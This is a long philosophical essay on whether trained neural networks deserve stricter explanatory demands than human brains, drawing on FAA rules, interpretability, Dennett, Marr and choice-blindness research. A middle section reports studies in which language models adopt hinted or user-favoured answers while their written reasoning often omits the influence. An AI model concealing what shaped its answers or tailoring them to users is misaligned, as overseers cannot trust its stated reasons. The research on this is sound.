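# Should engineered systems be held to higher explanatory standards than evolved ones?

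## What would it mean to ask more explanation of a machine than of a brain?

An explanatory standard is how much people must know about why a system behaves as it does before they trust it, use it or say they understand it. Nobody can describe in detail how a pilot's brain lands an aircraft or how a judge's brain weighs testimony, yet airlines and courts rely on both. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, are similar in that their makers can rarely explain from the inner workings why a network gave one answer rather than another. This is usually called opacity. Many people find it less excusable in a network than in a brain, because people built the process that produced the network. Others reply that machines no more opaque than people should not be held to a higher explanatory standard, which is known as the parity argument.

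In aviation, pilots and autopilots take turns at the same controls, and one regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides what evidence to require for each before allowing it to fly.

The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) requires even the first officer of an airliner to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which ordinarily means being at least 23 and having flown 1,500 hours. The other conditions, listed in the federal regulations under *§ 61.153 Eligibility requirements* (eCFR), include English, good moral character, earlier licences, a knowledge test and a practical test. None of them concerns how the applicant's brain produces these abilities. The neurological standard lists disqualifying conditions, and a history of epilepsy, or of a blackout that no doctor can explain, normally rules an applicant out.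 Even after such a blackout, the FAA does not strictly require a cause to be found. According to its *Unexplained Loss of Consciousness (ULOC)* (2023), a pilot who has gone two years without symptoms may submit a neurologist's report for review, and if the tests found no cause, the neurologist should say so in the report.

The autopilot faces a more demanding review. Under the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), its manufacturer typically combines analysis, laboratory tests, simulation and flight tests, analyzes the effects of failures, and gives the crew a way to disconnect the system quickly. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) also limits the probability of the worst aircraft system failures, those that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single fault may cause one. Where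 a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the manufacturer can write down every requirement, check that the list is complete and correct, and verify that the design meets it. The same guidance sets no such limit for crew error, because the FAA says quantifying its probability is "not currently considered feasible".

So the regulator does ask more of the machine, though much of the extra is failure analysis and careful records. The comparison is also imperfect, because the FAA approves the autopilot as part of a cockpit whose pilots can take over. The explanation comes from the design work. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA observes that conventional methods "assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design". This assumption is reasonable for a conventional autopilot but not for a neural network.

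### Designed, trained and evolved systems

In a designed system, such as a bridge or a hand-written program, someone chose each part for a known purpose. Natural selection shaped evolved systems, and growth and learning also shape each brain. For a trained system, people choose only a procedure, some data and a goal, and the procedure then produces the inner workings.

The FAA makes the same distinction when it describes AI as "learned, rather than designed". It explains that an engineer can normally derive a component's requirements from the system's, and the system's from the aircraft's, and justify each step. But a trained network's lowest level consists of thousands of numbers used in basic arithmetic, and nobody can trace them to a higher-level requirement.

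Real machines mix the categories, of course. A trained network runs on designed chips, inside designed software. Nor does every neural network come from training: the early researchers McCulloch and Pitts wrote every connection of their small networks by hand. The practice has lately come back in an odd form. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), AI agents set a network's numbers directly, under a rule that their edits be interpretable and, on some tasks, that no training take place. And in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), language models wrote a small network that steered a real tractor, with so few active connections that a control engineer could audit it. "Trained" is therefore a description of how a network got its insides, and "neural network" is not a synonym for it. (Whether the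 tractor controller counts as fully designed is a nice question, given that its designer was itself a trained system.)

### How a network gets its weights

A neural network is a long calculation built from small ones. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Its output feeds the neurons in the next layer. After training, the weights stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations.

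Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the standard way of setting the weights. People first choose the architecture, meaning how many neurons there are and how they connect. They collect examples with the right answers attached, and they choose a loss function, which scores how wrong the network is. A common one is the squared difference between the right answer *y* and the network's answer *f*(*x*):

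loss = (*y* − *f*(*x*))²

Then a procedure called gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats.

A network with a single weight *w*, which computes *f*(*x*) = *wx*, can show the arithmetic. Suppose the only example is *x* = 2 with correct output *y* = 6, and *w* starts at 1. The network outputs 2, so the loss is (6 − 2)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is −2*x*(*y* − *wx*) = −16. If the makers set the step size at 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the output rises to 3.6. The next step raises *w* to 2.28 and the output to 4.56. After many more steps, *w* settles close to 3.

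Nobody chose 2.28, but with one weight anybody can see where the procedure is heading and why. A large language model is trained by the same kind of step, but it has billions of weights that all change at once, and its examples are stretches of text whose "right answer" is the next word or fragment of a word. In such a model, nobody can expect to look at one weight and say what it is for.

When the loss is low enough, the makers test the network on examples they held back. They usually put it to use if it does well, and otherwise adjust the settings and train again. None of this requires anyone to know how the network works, which is a large part of why the method took over, and also why its products come without an explanation. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that compared with designing the behaviour of ordinary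 software, "you're sort of growing it". The comparison fits the weights, but it slightly understates the makers' control, since they choose the loss function.

Stein and Raidl distinguish "prediction opacity", not knowing what patterns the finished network relies on, from "learning opacity", not understanding how the weights changed during training. Learning opacity persists even for designers who can watch every step. This is hard to reconcile with the old idea of maker's knowledge, which holds that making a thing gives the maker special knowledge of it.

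### Levels of explanation

Suppose a chess program moves its knight to a square where it attacks the opponent's king and queen at once. We could explain the move in several ways. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to show this in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which distinguished three "stances" a person can take when predicting what a system will do.

From the physical stance, one would trace the electrical currents through the machine until they produced the knight move, which is possible in principle but hopelessly impractical. From the design stance, one would consult the program, which perhaps looks four moves ahead, adds up the value of the pieces in each resulting position and picks the best line. Anyone who follows those instructions can predict the knight move, provided the machine isn't broken. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a rational player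 that knows the rules and the position and wants to win. One would then expect the knight move because it wins the queen.

Dennett held that the intentional stance works whatever the system's origin or material, so we can explain a chess move by saying "it wanted the queen" whether the player is a person, a hand-written program or a trained network. He also remarked in 1971 that the best chess computers had already become too complex for their own designers to view from the design stance, which means opacity predates the training methods that people now blame for it.

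The intentional stance, though, assumes that the system is well designed for its goal, so it can't be used to predict the position in which the program will blunder. Dennett thought malfunctions could be predicted only from the physical stance, so the intentional stance leaves out much of what matters for safety.

The neuroscientist David Marr sorted explanations differently, by the questions one can ask about any machine that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply his three levels to neural networks. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that suits its purpose. The chess program, for example, computes the move most likely to win under the rules. The algorithmic level concerns how the program represents the board and what steps it takes to get from a position to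 a move. The implementation level concerns how the hardware carries out those steps.

Suppose a trained network, rather than the hand-written program, makes the same knight move. Its makers know the implementation level completely, including the exact value of every weight. They know something about the computational level because they chose the score that training improved, although the network may have picked up some other aim that happened to agree with that score on the training games. They don't have an account of the algorithmic level, because no programmer wrote an instruction to look for double attacks. If some part of the network does that job, somebody has to find it.

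A complete description of a network can fail to explain it. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could write out a language model as a single enormous mathematical function and still not understand its behaviour in any particular case. They want a mechanistic explanation, which identifies the parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Interpretability research examines a network's weights and activations to find such explanations.

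*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out working assumptions of mechanistic interpretability: that activations encode meaningful quantities called features, that layers combine features into circuits, and that these circuits implement algorithms that people can at least partly understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the last assumption as a conjecture and argue that the field's project is intractable if it is false. Anyone who demands an algorithm-level explanation of a machine may therefore be asking for something that no person could understand, and the same could turn out to be true of brains.

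### One decision, a general ability, a danger ruled out

People who ask for an explanation of a network may want any of three things, and much of the disagreement over standards comes from failing to distinguish them.

Some people want the reasons for one decision, such as why a chess program moved its knight or why a bank's system refused a particular loan. Attribution methods offer a partial answer by scoring how much each piece of the input influenced the output. Others want to know how the system manages a whole class of tasks, such as playing chess or translating French. Explaining that requires something closer to a mechanism, because influence scores cover only single cases. A safety regulator usually wants grounds for believing that the system will not do something dangerous, even in situations nobody has tried.

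Explaining a single decision, explaining how a system normally behaves, and ruling out a danger are separate tasks, and success at one does not ensure success at the others. Knowing why a chess program attacked the queen reveals little about how it handles endgames, and a good account of how it normally plays could easily omit a rare and disastrous fault. Engineers can also rule out a danger while explaining almost nothing. A mechanical stop that prevents an aircraft's control surface from moving past a certain angle works whatever the upstream software computes.

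The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft systems is a demand about danger. The FAA has particular trouble applying it to trained networks, because engineers ordinarily list the ways a component can fail and trace the effects of each, and a network's anomalous behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". The FAA suggests extensive stress testing, which provides evidence about the network's behaviour but doesn't explain its mechanism. Pilots face a different mix of demands. Examiners test their general ability without explaining it, doctors screen them for a few known dangers, and people mostly ask them for reasons after something has gone wrong. Anyone who thinks machines face a tougher standard than people should specify which of these demands is tougher.

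### Being entitled to ask and being obliged to answer

"We should demand more of machines" also contains two claims. The first is that makers and the public are entitled to demand a fuller account, because asking for one is possible and reasonable. The second is that makers are obliged to supply it.

The case for being entitled to more explanation from a machine than from a brain usually starts from access. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can read every weight in a network, change any activation they like and rerun the experiment exactly, which no examiner can do with a pilot's brain. But they stress equally that this access has not yet produced the higher-level understanding people want. Access therefore more readily justifies demanding that people examine a network than demanding that they explain it.

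An obligation has to fall on someone. In aviation, the FAA holds the developer responsible for how an AI system performs, and the developer must be able to give assurance that it is acceptable. That assurance may or may not require an explanation. A human copilot can be held personally accountable, but the FAA declines to treat AI as a copilot because AI, unlike its designer and maintainer, "is not accountable for anything".

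Either the entitlement or the obligation can exist without the other. If a hobbyist trains a small network and publishes the weights, anybody may study it, but the hobbyist hardly owes anyone a theory of how it works. A company that uses a trained network to control a car's brakes may owe its customers an account that no present method can produce, in which case either the company is excused from that duty or it should not sell the car. VandeHei and Allen report that every leading AI laboratory now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing, but this practice doesn't establish a duty, because a company can have good commercial reasons to study its product.

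A question about origin underlies both claims. Two networks could have exactly the same weights even if one was trained and the other was typed in by an engineer who can justify every number. They would behave identically on every input. If the engineer's network seems to deserve more trust, that is probably because somebody has an explanation of it, and that explanation would be just as good for the trained network.

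In practice, however, brains and machines are never matched like this. A pilot has an evolved brain that nobody can take apart and rerun, but she can answer for her own conduct, and her examiners have known the habits and failings of her species all their lives. Millière and Buckner argue that a test made for people supports conclusions about their abilities only because the testers already assume a good deal about how people perform the task, and that a machine may reach the same score by other means. A trained network differs from the pilot in more than its origin. It can be taken apart and rerun, its makers are accountable for it, and it fails in unfamiliar ways. Does the fact that people made it justify a stricter demand for explanation, or do only these other differences justify it? If only the other differences do, the same demand would apply to anything that had them, whatever its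 origin.

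## Is it a double standard to ask more of a machine than of a person?

People apply a double standard when they ask more of one party than of another and no difference between the parties justifies it. Psychologists have gathered some evidence on whether people ask for more explanation from machines, while philosophers have mostly argued about whether anything would justify doing so.

### Do people ask more of machines?

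Some US states require companies that use hiring algorithms to explain the steps of the process, though no human recruiter has to explain every decision. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suspected that people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly think they understand how other people decide. Emma Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, describes three experiments that tested the idea.

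In one study, online participants read about a decision about whether a defendant was likely to reoffend, whether an MRI scan showed disease, or whom to hire after a video interview. Some read that a human expert would decide, others that an algorithm would, and all rated how well they understood the process. In all three scenarios, people who read about the expert rated their understanding higher. The researchers asked another group to explain how the expert or the algorithm would make the decision before rating their understanding, which tends to reduce overconfidence. Ratings fell for both, but further for the expert, and in some scenarios the gap disappeared.

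In the other two experiments, the researchers looked for the cause of the illusion. When they told participants that even non-experts could easily judge the risk of reoffending, participants claimed to understand the human expert better, but not the algorithm. Participants who reflected on how they differed from a radiologist claimed to understand the radiologist less, but reflecting on how they differed from an algorithm did not lower their claimed understanding of it. The researchers concluded that people project their own thinking onto an expert but not onto an algorithm.

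Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found much the same in medicine, in five experiments with 2,699 participants. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes one of them. Participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated how well they understood the process, wrote an explanation of it, and rated their understanding again. In figures the team presented in 2020, the average rating for the doctor fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale. For the algorithm it fell from 3.99 to 3.83, which was not a statistically significant drop. Writing an explanation therefore narrowed the gap between doctor and algorithm from 1.09 points to 0.69, a reduction of a little over a third. The remaining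 gap may also be an illusion, or people may really know more about doctors.

The same team showed some participants a single diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm assesses a mole. In one study, this cut the gap in claimed understanding from 1.10 points to 0.08, and the gap in willingness to use the service from 0.57 to 0.01. In a second study, with a different diagram, people claimed nearly equal understanding afterwards but still preferred the doctor by 0.58 points, so something besides understanding was putting them off the algorithm. The team's Google advertisements for a real skin-cancer app appeared 14,013 times. About 3.3% of viewers clicked when the advertisement said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and about 6.4% clicked when it said that the algorithm checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. That extra detail is far from a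 mechanistic explanation. People's sense of understanding seems easy to satisfy, which is a reason not to base the standard on it.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, with 2,475 participants, that asked more directly how much people want explanations. Samples chosen to represent the US (258 people) and the UK (246) rated the importance of being able to understand an AI's decisions at an average of 3.70 and 3.68 on a five-point scale, well above the midpoint (*d* = 0.57 and 0.54, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations). In a smaller experiment, 84 people considered an explanation more important when the stakes of a decision were higher (*d* = 0.33) and when the resource being allocated was scarce (*d* = 0.19).

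But participants readily gave up explanations. When 1,344 Americans had to choose a point on a scale from a perfectly accurate AI that nobody could explain to a perfectly explainable one that was never accurate, they leaned towards accuracy on average, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. The choice was somewhat loaded, since an AI with no accuracy is useless. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two five-day citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members, that considered the same trade-off. The jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy.

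None of these studies tested directly for a double standard by asking people how much explanation they would require from a doctor and from an algorithm before accepting the same diagnosis. Cadario and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood each one's decisions and how willing they were to use it, and Nussberger and colleagues asked only about AI. Institutional requirements are better evidence that people ask more of machines. Examples include the hiring rules and the FAA's design review, which applies to autopilots but not to pilots.

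### How well people report their own reasons

Judges may not know why they decided as they did, which would weaken the case for trusting their explanations over a machine's. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed a series of experiments in which people did not know what had influenced them. In the most famous, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical and the shoppers favoured the one on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice.

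Johansson and colleagues later showed participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face in each pair was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their "choice" by features that only the rejected face had. A listener could not easily have identified the swapped choices from the explanations. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in qualities such as certainty, specificity or emotion.

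Psychologists call this choice blindness, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms. The size of the effect is less settled. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people covertly detect swaps, so their failure to report them may overstate the effect. A preference between two strangers' faces is also weak, and a judge who has spent a week on a written ruling is unlikely to be persuaded that it went the other way. The stockings study should worry the judge more, because people there wrongly explained choices they had actually made.

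### How well language models report theirs

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested this reasoning much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people. The experimenter introduces an influence, confirms that it changed the answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Lie to Me* (2026), Richard Young gave 12 openly downloadable models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Some hints attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, others to the model's own supposed earlier response, and others to someone who had broken into the answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but their own supposed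 earlier response only 35.5%.

Those percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgement is measured. Young used another AI model as the judge, and when he switched to keyword matching combined with a panel of other models, the overall figure rose to 82.6%. He also reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of only 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas his own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible changes in the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

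*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to office work than hints in exam questions are. The researchers asked 15 openly downloadable models for opinions, for example on a county vote about resettling refugees, and let each model see evidence of the user's own views. The evidence was sometimes a plain summary in the user's message. At other times the model had to infer the views from raw emails or browsing history, or received them from a software tool. Between 43% and 58% of answers sided with the user, depending on the condition. On all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the evidence came through a tool rather than the user's message, and when the model had to infer the user's views rather than read a summary of them. Telling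 the models to state how each source had shaped their answers narrowed the difference between tool and message on seven models and widened it on four.

The finding that people noticed 13% of swaps while models acknowledged 69.7% of hints doesn't show that models are more candid, because noticing that someone has changed an outcome is different from mentioning an influence on it. Both lines of research show that a stated reason is poor evidence of what caused a decision, whether the reason comes from a person or a model.

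### The parity argument

The best-known version of the parity argument comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. It runs roughly like this:

1. People who make decisions cannot show the mental processes behind them, and are often mistaken about those processes.
2. We nevertheless accept a person's decision as justified when he or she gives adequate practical reasons, meaning reasons in terms of beliefs and aims.
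3. An algorithm that takes over such a decision does the same job, so reasons of the same kind should be enough to justify its output.
4. Researchers can already supply reasons of roughly that kind for neural networks, or soon will.
5. How much explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
6. So it is a mistake to demand an account of a network's inner workings where practical reasons would satisfy us from a person.

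Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations from what Dennett calls the intentional stance are enough. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, people don't want an account of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think a judge's reasons have the same form as Mary's but include more beliefs. Judges aren't very transparent either. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and a judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then look for a precedent to support it.

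Some explanations of machine decisions use styles borrowed from earlier research on car insurance. One style lists which facts about a driver counted for or against her, and how strongly. Another tells her what would have changed the result, for instance that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night. These explanations tell her about as much as an insurance clerk would.

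Zerilli and colleagues were criticizing a 2018 report in which a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues objected that the requirement would exclude a system that makes better decisions than the people now making them, for failing a test that those people also fail. They still supported a legal right to explanation.

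They also considered reasons for treating machines differently. One reason is that a single algorithm's decisions may affect millions of people, but so do a supreme court's, and they would ask more of both because the stakes are higher. Another is that an algorithm cannot be punished, but they thought punishment exists to correct bad human motives, which machines do not have. This last reply overlooks the fact that a trained network can pick up an aim its makers did not intend, which is worrying whether or not we call that aim a motive.

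The premise about stakes is hard to deny as it stands. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, observes that we also ask people for more justification as the stakes rise. He says an applicant who asks why a bank's system denied them credit wants a justification, not just a causal history. He places the burden on the system's users, who should be able to explain the decisions they base on it.

But the argument is strongest for single decisions, such as Mary's Saturday and the insurance quote. It doesn't obviously extend to a regulator who wants to rule out a danger. A pilot might give sincere and sensible reasons for her last landing, but they would not satisfy an examiner who wanted to know whether she was prone to seizures.

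### Networks with no reasons to state

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) give two arguments for a double standard. One is that practical reasons are not always available for a network, although premise 4 requires them to be.

They imagine a network that looks at 1,200 pixel values, *x*₁ to *x*₁₂₀₀, and reports whether a picture contains a dog. Inside, it combines the pixels into new quantities, and one that strongly affects the answer might be

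*x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅

Sometimes such a quantity corresponds to an edge or a patch of colour, but often it corresponds to nothing people have a word for. In that case we cannot say what the network "believes" about the picture, so we cannot give its reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a network a proper black box.

The styles of explanation from car insurance don't help. The network might have answered "dog" if the second pixel had been blue, but on the next picture that pixel may make no difference, so the explanation may not predict what the system will do, as Dennett requires of explanations from the intentional stance. Another program could produce an approximate explanation in ordinary words, but nobody could check it against the network's real reasons, because nobody can read those. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we can explain proper black boxes only at the level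 of design.

They may give up on the intentional stance too early. One can predict a good dog detector's answers quite well by supposing that it thinks there is a dog whenever there is one, without knowing anything about its internal quantities. This method fails on the pictures the network gets wrong, which are usually the ones people want explained. Their fallback is also weaker than it sounds. An engineer can describe the network's layers and print its weights, but for a network like this one, that description has already failed to explain anything.

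If the argument works, it doesn't really support a double standard. A recruiter who could give no reasons for her decisions would fail the test we ordinarily apply to people, and the network fails it too. The argument also doesn't depend on anyone having built the network, since it would apply equally to an animal or an alien that sorted pictures by quantities we have no words for.

Language models have changed the problem since 2022 because they can give reasons in fluent English on request. The complaint has shifted from machines being unable to state their reasons to the stated reasons possibly being false, as people's often are.

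### Do people live up to the reasons they give?

Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because she dislikes his photograph, but says it was for lack of experience. Peters (2022) points out in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that giving this reason in public puts her under pressure to act on it. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. So she tends to start treating experience as her reason, and her explanation becomes a better guide to her future decisions than it was to the original rejection. Philosophers call this process mindshaping.

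Peters finds support in the choice-blindness research. When experimenters showed the same pairs of faces again, participants who had defended a swapped photograph kept choosing that face over the one they had first picked. In another experiment, Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement and then led some of them to believe they had endorsed the opposite view. Many didn't notice, and some still held the new view a week later, especially those who had given reasons for it.

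The AI explanation systems that Peters had in mind work differently. One program makes the decision, and a second observes it from outside and produces a plausible account of how the decision was made. Suppose the first program predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the second reports that it used age, because the two are correlated in the records. The report doesn't change the first program, which keeps using ethnicity until a human notices. Peters adds that people may trust such a report more than they should, because they are used to hearing reasons from speakers who try to act in line with the reasons they give.

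He claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent for this reason. People are weak-willed, and he knew of no experiment comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. Even this modest claim doesn't help the rejected applicant, who still has a false explanation of his own case, however consistently the recruiter treats the next applicant. The experiments also weaken his claim as well as support it, since people were regulating themselves to fit opinions that the experimenters had covertly given them.

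The contrast with machines has also become less sharp. A reasoning model writes its reasons before its answer, and the same network reads them while producing the answer, so they can influence it. Richard Young cites work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut short or corrupted a model's written reasoning and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task. He also cites a proposal to train models for consistent reasoning, which narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasons. None of this gives a model colleagues who remember what it said earlier, but engineers could supply something similar by storing its stated reasons and checking later decisions against them. The difference Peters found is between people and a particular arrangement of programs, and it would disappear if someone arranged the programs differently.

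### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that AI is as transparent as people are. He argues that this doesn't settle the question, because AI and people might be equally opaque even though what is hidden in each is very different.

Hill says that no human official will decide to turn the universe into paper clips. Some writers on AI fear that a machine might do something like that by finding a strange way to fulfil its instructions. Hill doesn't insist that they are right, but he says that pointing to human opacity doesn't answer them, because the hidden processes in AI might produce such decisions, unlike those in people. A machine that also offered plausible human-style reasons would only make the danger harder to see.

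Hill makes the same point about discrimination, in answer to Zerilli and colleagues' reply that people are biased too. He argues that human racism is at least predictable, while an opaque AI may invent new forms of racism and new ways of hiding them. He considers human opacity acceptable because it is "stable, uniform, and safe". Human decision-making evolved slowly and works in much the same way in everyone, whereas AI systems change quickly and are built from different data for different goals.

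"Safe" needs some qualification, because people start wars and pilots have deliberately crashed airliners. But Hill's claim is comparative, so these examples don't refute it. People know that humans do such things, roughly how often they do them, and what some of the warning signs are, and they have built institutions around that knowledge.

The claim of uniformity is more doubtful. Two copies of a trained network are far more alike than any two pilots, so whatever testers learn about one copy holds for every other. Hill worries about the variety between different networks and between successive versions. This variety would shrink if companies kept each version in service longer.

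Hill says explicitly that his argument does not depend on origin. He writes that if there were one kind of opaque AI that changed as slowly as we do, and long observation had shown it to be as predictable as humans, there might be no relevant difference between it and us. He also writes that if there were new and varied kinds of human who developed as fast as AI and might be as indifferent to our concerns, we should not let them decide for us.

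This is the best of the replies because it explains why someone could reasonably accept a pilot's opacity and reject a network's without being prejudiced against machines. But it doesn't quite support Hill's conclusion that AI needs a higher standard of transparency. People have experience with pilots that they lack with a new network. A mechanistic explanation might make up for that, but by Hill's own account, so might a long record of predictable behaviour. His argument justifies asking for more evidence about unfamiliar systems, and an explanation is only one kind of evidence.

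### Design faults, and control over the design

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. An automatic system was meant to push the nose down when it rose too far. The system relied on a single sensor, which failed, and it pushed the nose down when it should not have.

Günther and Kasirzadeh use the crash to argue that practical reasons are sometimes not enough. From the intentional stance, the system falsely "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation is coherent but useless for preventing the next crash, because it leaves out the fact that one faulty sensor could bring down the aircraft. Someone has to look at the design to find that out.

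They concede that the same is true of people. If a man shouts obscenities because of a neurological disorder, we explain it by the disorder and not by a wish to insult anyone. Aviation doctors also look for a medical cause when they investigate a pilot's blackout. So when either a person or a machine malfunctions, we should look for a cause beneath the reasons.

Günther and Kasirzadeh still think a double standard is justified, for two reasons. The first is that we can usually examine an algorithm's design, while neuroscience can't yet trace a person's beliefs and intentions to the wiring of the brain. Zerilli and colleagues had agreed that any decision should be as transparent as is reasonably practical, but wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody thought algorithms could be made more transparent than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh do think so, and infer that we should ask more of algorithms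 by default. Their second reason, which they mention without developing, is that people have a right to privacy and machines don't. That right might protect a pilot's brain from inspection even if inspection were easy.

The arguments from feasibility and privacy don't depend on whether a system was engineered or evolved. If surgeons could read a brain as easily as engineers read a program, and the patient consented, the argument from feasibility would apply to the brain. That argument would not apply to a machine if its designers had lost the plans.

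The other reason is that we can design algorithms as we like, but cannot easily rewire a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes us more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than for other people's, so we should hold algorithms to a higher standard. They treat the higher standard as a default that other considerations can override, for example if it would keep a powerful but opaque system out of use where it could achieve a breakthrough.

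This is the only one of these arguments in which it matters that people made the machine, and even here the maker and whoever controls the machine can be different. A hospital that buys a diagnostic network and can switch it off or have it retrained has some control over it without having built it. A company that has published its network's weights can no longer change the copies other people have downloaded. Whether makers have a moral duty to understand their products is a separate question, but any duty based on control would apply to the hospital too.

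The example also comes from a designed system, and the argument changes for a trained one. People chose to rely on one sensor, so it is fair to ask them why, and an engineer could have spotted the danger by reading the specification. If the makers of a trained controller connected it to only one sensor, they would have made the same mistake, and they could find it in the same way without understanding its weights. But suppose they connected it to two sensors, and during training the network came to rely almost entirely on one of them. Nobody chose that, and no specification would record it. The makers could still correct the fault by retraining the network, but they would first have to discover it.

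## Does building the training process tell you how the product works?

Companies that train neural networks often say they don't understand them. Some critics find this absurd, because the companies wrote the training program, chose the data and can print out every weight. These critics are relying on the idea of maker's knowledge, which is several centuries old and has usually been applied to things much simpler than a neural network.

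### What a maker knows

Plato held nearly the opposite view. In the *Republic* he argued that the horseman who uses reins and a bit has knowledge of them, while the cobbler and the smith who make them have only correct beliefs. Floridi, in *A Defence of Constructionism*, thinks Plato was mistaken, since knowing how to drive a car doesn't tell you how to fix it when it breaks down.

In 1656, Thomas Hobbes thought people could prove things in geometry because they draw its lines and figures themselves. A geometer who draws a circle by sweeping a taut string around a peg knows from drawing it that every point on it is equally far from the peg. Hobbes thought political philosophy could be proved in the same way, since "we make the commonwealth ourselves". But people did not make stones or animals, so they have to infer their causes from their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of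 Philosophy's *Hobbes' Philosophy of Science*, he concluded that we can know only the possible causes of natural things.

Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, later reduced the idea to a slogan: the true and the made are interchangeable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico*, he used it against Descartes, who had treated clear and distinct ideas as the source of truth. Vico objected that the mind does not know how it is made because it does not make itself.

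If Hobbes and Vico were right that we know only what we make, we could expect a full explanation of a machine but only guesses about a brain. That would be a principled reason to hold machines to a higher explanatory standard. But the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whom Floridi quotes, pointed out in 1974 that the same idea could just as easily have made people pessimistic about what they can know. He traced it to sceptics and theologians who wanted to show how far God's knowledge exceeds ours. If we know only what we make, how well we can know a thing depends heavily on how much of it we made.

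Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, defines maker's knowledge more exactly, as knowledge of a fact that one can have by acting on the world to make that fact true. In his example, Alice puts two spoons of sugar in Bob's coffee while he is out of the kitchen. Bob has to taste the coffee or ask to find out whether it is sweet, but Alice knows without checking because she meant to sweeten it and did.

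Alice has this knowledge because she planned for the coffee to be sweet and made it so herself. Floridi assumes that she succeeded. If she picked up the salt by mistake, she lacks this knowledge. Her knowledge is also limited to what she planned, so adding sugar doesn't teach her how sugar acts on the tongue.

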